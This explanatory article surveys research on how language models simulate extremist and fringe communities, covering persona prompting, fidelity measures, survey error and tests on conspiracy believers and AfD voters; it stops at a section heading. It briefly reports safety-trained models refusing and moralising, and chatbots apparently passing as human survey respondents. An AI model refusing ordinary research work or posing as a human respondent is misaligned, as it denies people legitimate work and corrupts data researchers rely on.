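# How faithfully language models simulate extremist and fringe communities, and whether they should

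## What does it mean for a language model to simulate an extremist or fringe community?

Researchers use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as stand-ins for people. A model answers a survey, writes posts or joins a conversation as a member of some group would. Most of this work simulates ordinary populations such as voters or patients, but some simulates groups that are hard to reach and sometimes dangerous, such as conspiracy believers, jihadist propagandists, members of pro-anorexia forums and incels (men who define themselves by their failure to find sexual partners, many of them hostile to women).

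The simplest case is a questionnaire. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) took 126 statements from psychological scales of conspiratorial thinking, such as the claim that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. They gave the statements one at a time to four models and asked for a score from 1 to 5 and a short justification for each. In one version of the test, the instructions also included a "Beliefs" field filled with other statements from the same scales. Average agreement with the conspiracy items then rose above 4.5. This shows that the models followed the instruction, but not whether real believers would answer the same way, because the human averages used for comparison came from an earlier questionnaire study, not from people who held the listed beliefs.

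### How a model comes to speak for a group

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". To generate text, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats.

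Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet, until its probabilities match that text. The internet contains hate speech and false information, so the resulting "base model" can continue a racist rant as readily as a recipe. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe such a model as a mixture of speakers. In their notation u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far, and z is the state of the unknown speaker, with his or her beliefs, goals and mood:

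p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The conversation so far makes some speakers more probable than others, and the continuation reflects all of them in proportion to their probability. If the text opens like a post from a flat-earth forum, the speakers who write such posts influence the continuation most. On this view, simulation depends more on narrowing the range of speakers already in the training text than on teaching the model a new character.

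Most people never use a base model, because developers train it a second time to make it helpful, polite and unwilling to produce harmful content. This second stage is called safety training, or alignment in much of the research literature. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) describe its usual parts in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*. Developers train the model on many instructions paired with good replies, which for offensive requests are refusals. Then evaluators, usually people, compare several of the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the ones the evaluators prefer.

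Safety training makes a model better at following an instruction to play a role, but Lyman and colleagues also report less varied output, more refusals and occasional moral lectures. They conclude that neither base models nor safety-trained models are better for every purpose. Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. The base models assigned human text about the same probability as their own output, while the safety-trained versions assigned it far lower probability than their own. This means safety training makes the speaker z nearly independent of the conversation c, so the model writes in much the same assistant voice whoever it is meant to simulate. The dialogues came from ordinary users, though, and the loss of range may be larger or smaller for extremist talk.

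Persona prompting, one of the two main ways to make a model speak for a particular group, means telling the model in its instructions whom to speak as, without changing the model itself. The description can consist of demographic facts, a list of beliefs as in the conspiracy questionnaire, a life story, or a sample of someone's past posts. This method takes almost no resources and works on any model that accepts instructions, but a short description fits many different people. If the prompt specifies a forty-year-old man who distrusts vaccines, one run may produce a devout farmer and the next a secular yoga teacher. Neither is an error because, as Kang and colleagues point out, the experimenter never specified which one was meant. A long first-person life story narrows the possibilities to nearly one person.

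Fine-tuning, the alternative, is further training of an existing model on chosen text, such as the archive of one forum. The model then reproduces the forum's vocabulary and assumptions without being told to imitate them. The researcher needs to be able to alter the model's internal numbers and to have enough of the community's writing to train it on. Adding fine-tuning or a persona description does not always make the text more realistic. In tests on ordinary social-media replies, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) found that both sometimes made machine text easier to detect.

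### Extremist and fringe communities

An extremist community is a group that believes hostility or violence toward an out-group is necessary or justified. This definition follows Berger's *Extremism* (2018), which describes extremists as believing that their own group cannot succeed, or even survive, without hostile action toward outsiders. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks and discrimination to genocide, and violent extremism is the narrower case in which extremists believe violence is necessary. Berger counts a belief as extremist only if it treats the need for hostility as unconditional. For example, demanding the arrest or deportation of all of a religion's adherents is extremist, but disapproving of its tenets is not.

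A fringe community is a small group whose beliefs most people reject, whether or not it is hostile or violent. Many groups are both fringe and extremist, but neither term implies the other. People who believe that governments hide alien visitors may wish no one harm. A pro-anorexia forum endangers its own members without requiring hostility toward an out-group. Conversely, Berger counts the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States, as extremist, even though state governments backed them.

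Not everyone accepts a definition of this kind. McGill University's *Extremism*, a literature review, calls judging what is extreme subjective and describes extremists as typically holding political beliefs that few people in their own society share. By that standard, a movement could stop being extremist if enough people came to share its beliefs. Defining extremism is harder still for governments because they attach consequences to the word. The UK Government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* covers the promotion of an "ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" that aims to destroy others' rights, overturn liberal parliamentary democracy, or create a permissive environment for either. It exempts merely holding a belief, whatever its content. A man who privately thinks that a minority must be expelled is therefore an extremist under Berger's definition but not the British government's,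 so a survey of private beliefs will find extremists whom the official definition excludes.

The British text replaced one from 2011 about opposition to "fundamental British values". The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the 2011 text was more a glossary summary than a definition. Humanists UK welcomed some of the new wording in *Extremists 'negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others'* (2024) but found parts of it broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. In November 2026, Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs* described an internal document that reportedly lists concerns about immigration and multiculturalism among the characteristics of "Christian extremism". In a July 2026 article under Techdirt's *radical extremism* tag, Melinda Haas traced a wave of US terrorism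 prosecutions of left-wing protesters to a presidential directive. Anyone who builds a simulated "extremist" has to take a side in such disputes, if only by choosing whose posts go into the training data.

Evidence about how models simulate fringe groups does not carry over to extremist ones. Corso and colleagues note that models often refuse overtly racist requests but adopt a conspiratorial worldview with little resistance. A model that convincingly plays a believer in secret societies may therefore refuse to play a neo-Nazi, or play one who is unrealistically polite. Simulating a conspiracy believer may also require only agreement with a set of claims, which psychologists have measured in willing volunteers for years. But a simulation of a violent extremist must above all capture readiness to harm, and there is little questionnaire data from people such as jihadist propagandists.

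### Where the idea came from

Argyle and colleagues proposed that a language model contains many biases, each belonging to some part of the population, and that the right prompt could select among them. Critics had treated bias in such models as a single defect. Using GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, they wrote a short first-person backstory (ideology, party, race, sex, age and so on) for each of thousands of real participants in US surveys and had the model complete it. They called the result a silicon sample. Because the backstories came from real survey samples, the simulated population had the right mix of people even though the internet does not.

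In the first of three studies, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as survey participants had done. About 2,900 evaluators then judged lists from both sources, and thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people. The second study compared simulated and reported votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The tetrachoric correlation, which measures agreement between two yes-or-no answers and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.90 and 0.94 in each year. In the third study, GPT-3 received eleven of a person's survey answers and supplied the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong in the simulated data as in the human data.

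They claimed to have found algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely a conditioned model reproduces the links between ideas, attitudes and circumstances found in a real group. They asked for repeated evidence of it on four criteria.

- *Social science Turing test*: people cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: a reader of the response can work out key facts about the person in the prompt.
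- *Forward continuity*: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: ideas, demographics and behavior hang together in the model's output as they do in human data.

Some of these criteria guard against caricature better than others. A simulated incel who mentions his hatred of women in every sentence would easily pass backward continuity, because any reader could name the group. The criterion doesn't penalize exaggeration, though exaggeration was not the problem in the word-list study, where evaluators correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Only pattern correspondence would expose a population of caricatures, and it requires data from real members.

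The voting study also did conspicuously badly on one group, pure independents, who lean toward neither party. The correlation for them was 0.31 in 2012, 0.41 in 2016 and 0.02 in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists find these voters hard to predict too. That is fair, but a high average can still conceal a group for which the method barely works. Ma (2025), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, later reported similar unevenness in Germany, where the simulated answers matched supporters of the right-wing party AfD least well. Neither independents nor the voters of a large party make an extremist community, so these results show that coverage can be uneven but not how well models simulate extremists. In later work, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues treat validation of a model's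 output as central to any inference from it.

### Four things a simulation may have to reproduce

The four criteria concern what simulated people say and how their answers relate to one another. People who want to simulate an extremist or fringe community often want more. They may need to reproduce the group's range of attitudes, including its internal disagreements; its language; its collective behavior over time; or its reaction to an intervention, such as a ban or a counter-message. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. The clearest demonstrations of this come from ordinary populations, where researchers can compare simulations with real people.

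A simulation can reproduce a group's attitudes without reproducing how its members talk. In *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models*, Amirova, Fteropoulli and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play heart-failure patients in interviews about exercise, with one simulated patient for each real one. The main themes, which were beliefs that helped or hindered exercise, were strikingly similar in the real and simulated interviews. The differences in structure and tone were even more striking, and the team judged the model unfit for their research question.

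Pagan and colleagues had nine models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. In one experiment, they generated twenty candidates for each reply and kept either the one a detection program scored as most human-like or the one closest in meaning to the real user's reply. Selecting for human-sounding text lowered the match in meaning. A simulated member of an extremist forum could likewise use the forum's slang but express opinions that real members don't hold.

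Convincing language also doesn't show that a model can simulate a community's collective behavior. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw a real Reddit discussion beside a generated one and had to pick the real one. This tests whether a model can imitate a finished conversation, but not whether it can reproduce how a forum changes over time, as newcomers learn its jargon, moderate members leave, factions split off, and a ban on one platform sends members to another. A model could produce a flawless thread every time and still get these changes wrong, because no single thread contains them. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats simulating individuals and simulating whole societies as separate tasks, with separate methods of evaluation.

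Moderators and counter-extremism workers care most about whether a simulation can predict reactions to an intervention. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) gives the best evidence that realistic answers do not guarantee this. It used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries that tested eleven messages and exercises meant to change views and behavior on climate. Three small models, since overtaken by stronger ones, predicted each participant's answers from his or her profile. On a 100-point scale, the predictions missed the real answers by 24 to 26 points on average, hardly worse than two ordinary statistical baselines at 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of how much each intervention changed the answers were off by about 9 points, twice the baselines' error. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic individual answers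 made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome.

Part of the problem was that the models linked action too closely to belief. The correlation between climate belief and climate action was 0.11 among the human participants but 0.39 in one model's simulated data. This kind of error would matter a great deal for extremism, where most of the practical interest is in the difference between people who hold violent views and the few who act on them. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proposes judging simulations first by whether they get the direction of such effects right.

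A simulation can predict behavior correctly but get the reasons for it wrong. *What People Almost Did* (2026) uses the example of two women who miss a call from a public health service, where one case calls for a different way of communicating and the other for more outreach. Similarly, two members of an extremist forum might stop posting after a warning, one because he has lost interest and the other because he has moved to a private channel. If a simulation reproduced only the drop in posts, the warning would appear to have worked in both cases.

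## How can a simulation be checked when the people it represents are few and hard to survey?

To judge whether a simulated group resembles the real one, researchers need data on the real group. For voters, they get it from surveys. Surveys are much less reliable for extremist and fringe communities because members are rare and a few careless answers from people outside the group can distort the results.

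### What a national survey can show about 2% of the public

Suppose a fringe community makes up 2% of the public. A random survey of 1,000 people then reaches about 20 members. If half of them agree with some statement, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

or 22 percentage points either way. A simulation that put agreement at 30% and one that put it at 70% would both be consistent with the survey. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 385 members, and therefore a survey of more than 19,000 people. Even this assumes that members answer surveys as readily as everyone else, which is doubtful for people who distrust universities or fear prosecution.

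A close match to national opinion is almost no evidence that a model can simulate a small community. If the community makes up 2% of the public, a model could be wrong about every member and exactly right about everyone else, and its national figure would be off by at most 2 points. That is less than the usual margin of error of about 3 points in a survey of 1,000.

Nor are all the apparent members real. If 1% of the other 980 people tick the group's box carelessly or as a joke, they add about 10 false members to the 20 real ones, so a third of the apparent group is false. Suppose that 2 of the 20 real members approve of violence, and that the 10 false ones split evenly. The survey will show 7 approving out of 30, or 23%, when the true figure is 10%. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the false members multiply along with the real ones. (The same arithmetic produces false alarms when a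 program screens a population for rare extremists.)

Even very reliable questions have this problem. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner re-examined a claim that non-citizens vote in US elections, using a survey that asked the same 19,000 or so people about their citizenship in 2010 and again in 2012. Only 20 people, about 0.1%, switched from citizen to non-citizen, but they made up almost a fifth of the 105 people who called themselves non-citizens in 2012. Three of the 20 had voted in 2010, compared with none of the 85 who gave the non-citizen answer both times.

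Quality checks don't remove all such people. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) looked for self-contradiction in a 60,000-person US survey after the polling firm had removed people who rushed or gave nonsensical answers. They flagged anyone who wanted abortion both always allowed and always illegal, or who wanted both more and fewer police. This caught about 10% of all respondents, but 29% of the 839 who identified as transgender. Removing the flagged respondents widened Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among transgender voters from 59 points to 69. Transgender people are just one example of a small group, and the same thing can happen to any group that people join by ticking one box. In a separate experiment, pointing out a contradiction to respondents didn't make them more careful afterwards.

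### Careless answers make extremism look common

The best-studied case is support for political violence. A widely used survey question asks Americans how justified they think it is for their own party to use violence to advance its goals. It has five possible answers, and analysts have counted all of them except "not at all" as support, so someone who answers at random has a four in five chance of appearing to support violence.

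Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, ran four experiments with 4,904 people to measure how much inattentive respondents inflate estimates of that support. Participants read about a specific crime and then had to name the state where it happened. In the first experiment, 31% couldn't. If they all answered the standard question at random, 80% of their answers would count as support, so the survey would show about 25% support even if nobody in the country supported violence. In an experiment about a political murder, 34% of those who failed the check called the shooting justified, against 4% of those who passed. The median earlier estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5%, and the team's median estimate was 2.9%.

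Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who developed the standard question, objected in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* that the state is a minor detail in a 100-word story. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss it and to endorse violence sincerely, so discarding everyone who fails could remove real supporters. They also stress that results depend heavily on the question. Across their own items, violent responses ranged from 1% to 80%, with the highest figure for the violence of the American Revolution.

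In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answer that an independent team found the same upward bias with a different attention check and different questions. They had also estimated support for the murder with the people who failed the check included. With no assumption about those people's real views, the 95% interval widens from 1.8–4.2% to 0.9–25%. Under assumptions they consider generous, support is at most 6.9%. Kalmoe and Mason are right that a filter can't show what inattentive people believe, but random answering remains the better explanation for most of the gap. In the murder experiment, 87% of the people who failed the check still wanted the gunman charged.

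Some surveys still produce high estimates of support for political violence. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that 32.8% of a national panel in 2022, and 25.3% in 2023, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of several political aims. Estimates may differ partly because respondents have different situations in mind. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025) describes a survey by Ryan Kennedy that used an AI system to ask follow-up questions and found far fewer supporters than recent polls had. In a commentary for TribLive, Kennedy wrote that only about 3% of respondents were thinking of the United States today, and one was thinking of the American colonists.

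Similar errors affect surveys of fringe beliefs and behavior. An online poll in December 2023 found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center (2024) asked the same question of a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses and got 3%. In an earlier experiment with people who sign up online to take surveys for rewards, 12% of those under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated a US government survey in which 4% of respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach. In the new samples, everyone who reported swallowing household cleaners had failed checks for careless or false answers.

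Researchers can't correct for mischievous answers by subtracting a standard percentage. *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands* flagged only 2.5% of its respondents as mischievous, while earlier work on conspiracy beliefs had flagged 21% and 22%. *Too humble for words* also casts doubt on the idea that a fixed share of people will claim to believe that lizardmen run the earth, since the amount of trolling depends on who is asked and about what.

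If a survey overstates how common extreme views are, checking a simulation against it favors models that exaggerate those views. A model whose simulated young adults denied the Holocaust 20% of the time would match the 2023 poll, while one that got 3% would look far too mild. Careless answers can also create false links between traits. With the standard question and all respondents, Westwood and colleagues found that going from the least to the most aggressive personality raised support for violence by 82 points. The difference was 20 points when they used only attentive respondents and asked about a specific act. A simulation in which every aggressive man endorses violence would fit the first result better than the second, more reliable one.

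Some of the survey respondents used as a benchmark may also be language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study in which the survey company Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve suppliers as probably not human, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor enough to suggest scripted bots. Chatbots tested on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure of quality, so ordinary attention checks would not catch them. Sean Westwood, who had warned in 2025 that AI could threaten online surveys, replied that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't released its detector. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues complain that he withheld his code. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise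 it. Contamination is probably small for now on good panels, but even a little can distort the results for a rare group.

### Four measures of a match

Even with clean data, no single number can establish that a simulation is faithful. A good test needs at least four.

- *Difference in means*: how far apart the two groups' average answers are.
- *Distance between distributions*: how far apart the full spreads of answers are. One version, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn one group's spread into the other's.
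- *Ratio of variances*: the variance of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A value below 1 is a sign of flattening, which means showing a group as more uniform than it is.
- *Match of correlations*: whether answers to different questions go together as strongly in the simulation as in the real group.

Ten members of an imaginary UFO forum rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that vaccines do more harm than good and that the moon landings were staged. Simulation A puts almost everyone in the middle on both questions. Simulation B gets the number of people choosing each answer exactly right, but gives each member the same answer to both questions.

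| | Real members | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to each question | four 1s, two 3s, four 5s | one 2, eight 3s, one 4 | four 1s, two 3s, four 5s |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from real distribution | 0 | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Variance | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Ratio of variances | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Correlation between the two questions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The real forum and both simulations have the same mean. But the real forum is bitterly divided, while the people in Simulation A have no strong views. Simulation B has two camps that disagree about everything, and only the correlation distinguishes it from the real forum.

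Simulation B's mistake is common in practice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the demographic and political profiles of ordinary Americans from three surveys. The simulated people's answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's. The strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, had the worst result. The paper scores a whole questionnaire by finding the difference between the simulated and real correlations for every pair of questions, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

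Any test of a small group should ask simulated people the same questions twice to check their consistency. Making a model's answers more random lowers the excess correlations, but it also makes each simulated person inconsistent. On one model, such remedies cut consistency to between 33% and 59% of the level among real people asked again after ten days.

The other safeguard is a "human floor", the error between two separate samples of real people, which even a perfect simulation could not be expected to beat. On one survey the floor was 1.10, and the team's improved method had an error of 1.68. With only 20 real members, the floor would be so high that almost any simulation could pass, because a correlation of 0 measured on 20 people has a margin of error of roughly ±0.44.

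Another test is whether the simulation is more accurate than an estimate made from the available real data alone. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models each answer a national survey of media use as about 8,000 invented Koreans, then used some of the real responses to correct the results. The corrected simulation beat a statistical estimate made from the same real responses only when there were fewer than roughly 250 to 860 of them, and then by at most 2.3 points. Samples of extremists will usually be smaller than that, so a simulation might add something, but with so few members to compare it with, nobody could be confident that it had.

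### Forum archives, leaked chats and former members

When members of a community won't answer surveys, researchers can instead check a simulation against what those members have written. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave a model up to 29 of a user's past replies on X or a news site, sometimes with a short biography, and had it predict that user's next reply. A program then compared the prediction with the real reply for wording, length and meaning. This tests operational validity, which is agreement between a simulation's measured outputs and data from the real system. It is a stricter test than asking whether a reply sounds plausible.

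But an archive is also a biased sample. The news site's moderators had already deleted abusive comments. The team dropped posts containing links or images, which its models couldn't process, and users with fewer than four replies. These choices are reasonable for ordinary users, but on an extremist forum they would remove many of the threats, propaganda links, memes and people who mostly read. Archives also overrepresent whoever posts most. If 5 members out of 100 write half the posts, a model that imitates those 5 will match half the archive. Because few members state their age, job or private doubts, forum posts are a much better benchmark for a group's language than for its range of attitudes.

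Leaked chats can help check a simulation, because members wrote them for one another and moderators may not have cleaned them up. They can contain planning, quarrels and doubts that members keep off a public forum. However, a leak covers only the groups that someone infiltrated or hacked, and only the period when that person had access. Whoever leaked it may have chosen the most damaging parts. Members who suspected an informer will have been guarded, and some of the bravado is aimed at other members.

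Of these substitutes, only interviews with former members let a researcher ask the same questions the simulation answered. They can also reveal reasons, such as why someone stopped posting. But former members may have been less committed all along, and they describe their old beliefs from memory, often after years of explaining them to families, courts or counselors. A simulation that matches their answers may be a good model of people who are about to leave. The most convincing evidence that a simulation captures current members' attitudes would be agreement with sources that have different biases, such as both a leaked chat and interviews with former members of the same group.

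### Text already in the training data

Another weakness of testing against public archives is that a model's training text may include the forum used as the benchmark. A model that has memorized a thread can reproduce its replies without being able to predict what the same members would write about anything new. The test score would then be too high, and most misleading about the new events and interventions that moderators care about.

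Even when researchers split an archive of posts into training and test portions, a model may already have seen the test posts. Schwager and colleagues kept each user's posts in a single portion, so they never tested a fine-tuned model on a person whose posts they had used to fine-tune it. But their English posts date from August 2023 or earlier, before the models were released, so some could have been in the models' original training data.

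The simplest protection is to test on material written after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Kim and Cho give January 2025 as the cutoff for one of their models, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their summer 2025 survey wave falls after that date, but their summer 2024 wave doesn't. The developer of their other model, EXAONE, hasn't disclosed a cutoff, so the same comparison isn't possible for it. But a forum may have new slang, enemies and members by the time the later material is written, so a model that simulated the earlier community well can still fail the test because its information is out of date.

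Researchers can also test directly for memorization by giving the model the first half of an old post and checking whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A match is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out, since a model can learn a forum's arguments without memorizing any post. Private material is safer to test with, but once someone puts a leaked chat online, developers may include it in the training data of later models.

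## How accurately do prompted models answer as members of small or extreme groups?

Researchers have tested prompted models as conspiracy believers and as voters for far-right and small parties. No one seems to have published a test of how accurately a model answers a survey as a violent extremist. In the existing tests, models readily take on the opinions listed in a prompt but are often wrong about the opinions it leaves out, which are the ones a researcher would want to learn about.

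### Conspiracy believers

The most direct test on a fringe belief is the conspiracy questionnaire by Corso and colleagues. They sorted its 126 statements into five themes: nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, science deserves mistrust, the public never learns the truth, and UFOs are real. As controls, they used a set of oddball questions unrelated to conspiracies and a measure of actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other opinions and evidence against one's own.

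Four models that anyone can download answered the questions: Qwen3, Mistral Small, Gemma 3 and a version of Gemma 3 without its safeguards. With no persona, their average agreement on the 1-to-5 scale was 3.8 for hidden truth, 3.4 for the idea that nothing is a coincidence and 2.2 for UFOs. Corso and colleagues speculate that developers train models to reject specific false claims, such as alien visits, but that they pay less attention to general suspicion.

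For five of the statements, the team could compare the models with human averages that other psychologists had published in 2013.

| Statement (shortened) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The public never hears about many very important events | 4.10 | 3.9 |
| Politicians usually hide their true motives | 4.05 | 3.9 |
| Secret organizations greatly influence politics | 3.62 | 3.0 |
| Events that seem unconnected often result from secret activities | 2.88 | 3.8 |
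| Government agencies closely monitor all citizens | 2.56 | 3.0 |

The models came close on the first two statements, which most people accept. They were furthest off on hidden links between events, at 3.8 against 2.88. People's average scores for the statements about secret organizations and government monitoring differed by more than a point. The models' figure is 3.0 for both, apparently because it is an average over the whole theme, so the comparison can't show whether the models distinguish the two claims. Five statements are too few to establish how well a model matches the general public, let alone believers.

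The team next gave the models 160 personas based on real people, with five for each combination of age, sex, race, wealth and political party. The personas pulled answers toward 3, the neutral midpoint. The pull was strongest on statements the models had disagreed with, so on average the personas made the answers more conspiratorial. This happened for every demographic group. A researcher who used such personas to simulate ordinary citizens would therefore find extra belief in conspiracies caused only by adding a persona.

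The personas who agreed most were older, poorer, non-white and Republican. Research on real people partly supports this profile, but it finds either more conspiracy belief among the young or no difference by age. In the models' written justifications for older personas, the word "age" was especially common, along with "retired" and "experience", which suggests that the models treated the label in the prompt as a reason for the answer.

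In the last experiment, the prompt listed beliefs from a single theme and the models then answered questions on all the themes. A persona that believed in UFOs, for example, also judged whether scientists deceive the public. For questions on the same theme as the prompt, the team tested the models on a fifth of the statements, which it had left out of the prompt. The rise to above 4.5 occurred for every conspiracy theme, while answers to the control questions barely changed and demographic differences mostly faded.

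Some spillover between themes is realistic, because the psychological scales behind the questionnaire are based on the idea that general suspicion leads people to accept many different theories. But if the average is above 4.5, fewer than one answer in six can be a 1 or a 2, which leaves little room for people who are certain about aliens but trust their doctors. Without a matched sample of real believers, nobody knows how many such people a faithful simulation should contain.

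The most telling failure is in one of the control sets, where personas with conspiracy beliefs scored slightly higher on open-minded thinking than the models had scored without personas. In people, the two are negatively related, even though believers may well see themselves as open-minded. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate a taste for alternative explanations with an open mind. The models had learned what believers agree with, but got the direction wrong on a trait that the prompt didn't mention. These are mid-sized models from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

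A better test would find people who hold the listed beliefs, build a persona from each, and compare the model's answers to other questions with theirs. The data may already exist in a Czech survey of 3,880 people, which asked about conspiracy narratives, trust and media habits. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) propose simulating those answers in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, but so far they have used the survey only to simulate votes.

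### Voters for far-right and small parties

In election studies, unlike the conspiracy study, every persona is based on a real person. In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024) described each of 1,905 participants in a German survey to GPT-3.5 and asked how that person had voted in 2017. The descriptions were in German and included age, income, religiosity, left-right position, views on immigration and inequality, and any party the person identified with. The model answered five times for each participant, and 46% of its answers matched the real vote.

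Like a national average, overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small group. Only 162 participants had voted for the far-right party AfD, so a model that never predicted an AfD vote would still be right about 91% of people on that question. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, call this the accuracy paradox. The usual remedy is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted AfD voters who really voted AfD) with recall (the share of real AfD voters whom the model found):

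F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model that finds no AfD voters scores 0. Von der Heyde and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of an ordinary statistical regression that used the same facts about each person.

| Vote | GPT-3.5 | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (center-right) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Greens | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| AfD (far right) | 0.33 | 0.58 |
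| Small parties | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The regression had an advantage because the team fitted it to the real votes. Even so, it shows that the descriptions contained information about AfD voters that GPT-3.5 didn't use. The gap between the two methods was wider for the AfD than for any other party, and GPT-3.5 also underestimated the AfD's total share of the vote.

The main reason was that GPT-3.5 relied on party identification. That works for people who name a party, but about twice as many participants had voted for the AfD as identified with it. Among the real voters, wanting less immigration made an AfD vote more likely. In GPT-3.5's predictions, the same attitude made a Green vote less likely but didn't make an AfD vote more likely. A simulation of an extremist community could similarly capture people who declare their membership but miss sympathizers who share its grievances without using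 its name.

A later model made the opposite mistake on the same survey. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o predicted too many votes for parties at both ends of the spectrum, the AfD and the Left, especially when the prompt left out party identification. The model hardly ever predicted that someone hadn't voted. The study also used a different method, taking the probability the model gave to each party's name rather than a written answer. Whatever the cause, researchers can't assume that prompted models understate the far right and adjust for it, because that adjustment would have made GPT-4o's error worse.

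*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) also found the AfD overrepresented, but in voting advice rather than simulated votes. Given a German sample's positions on three issues and the importance people attached to each, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, while just under 15% had voted for it. The 29% isn't a failed prediction, because Gemini wasn't asked to predict votes. But it does show the danger of inferring membership from opinions, since many people whose stated views pointed to the AfD had voted for another party.

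The best results come from the Czech parliamentary election of 2021, where Neruda and colleagues gave four OpenAI models ten facts about each survey participant. The prompts contained no party identification and no views on specific policies. Each model estimated how likely the person was to vote at all, and then how likely he or she was to choose each party. The simulated vote for party p was the sum over all participants i of

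P(i votes) × P(i chooses p, if voting)

divided by the same sum for all parties together. The best models missed the official vote shares by about 2.5 percentage points on average, which is comparable to good pre-election polls. They also reproduced the country's political blocs. In GPT-4o's answers, for instance, groups of people likely to support the populist party ANO were also likely to support the far-right SPD.

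Those 2.5 points are an average over nine categories, and the paper's text doesn't list the errors for individual parties. For a party with 4% of the vote, an error of that size would be more than half of its support. Memory may also have helped. When the team asked GPT-4.1 directly for the election result, it was off by only 0.5 points, so the model had learned the answer in training. Neruda and colleagues describe elections as an unusually easy case because the press writes so much about which kinds of people vote for which parties; it writes much less about who joins a closed chat group.

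All these parties are legal, and voting for one doesn't make someone an extremist, so the results for small parties are evidence about small groups but not extreme ones. The results also rest on few people, as only 73 participants in the German sample had voted for a small party.

### Support for political violence

No published study seems to have compared simulated and real respondents' answers to survey questions about political violence. The closest work is Ryan Kennedy's AI-assisted survey of real people. According to IDEA, many who had approved of "force" were thinking of legal pressure, soldiers acting as police, or historical struggles abroad. If a simulated respondent returns only a number, its answer is just as ambiguous, so matching the human percentage wouldn't show that the model had interpreted the question as people did.

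Such a test would also need to report results for supporters separately, because safety training may lead a model to condemn violence whoever it is playing. How often that happens is unknown.

### Too little variety within groups

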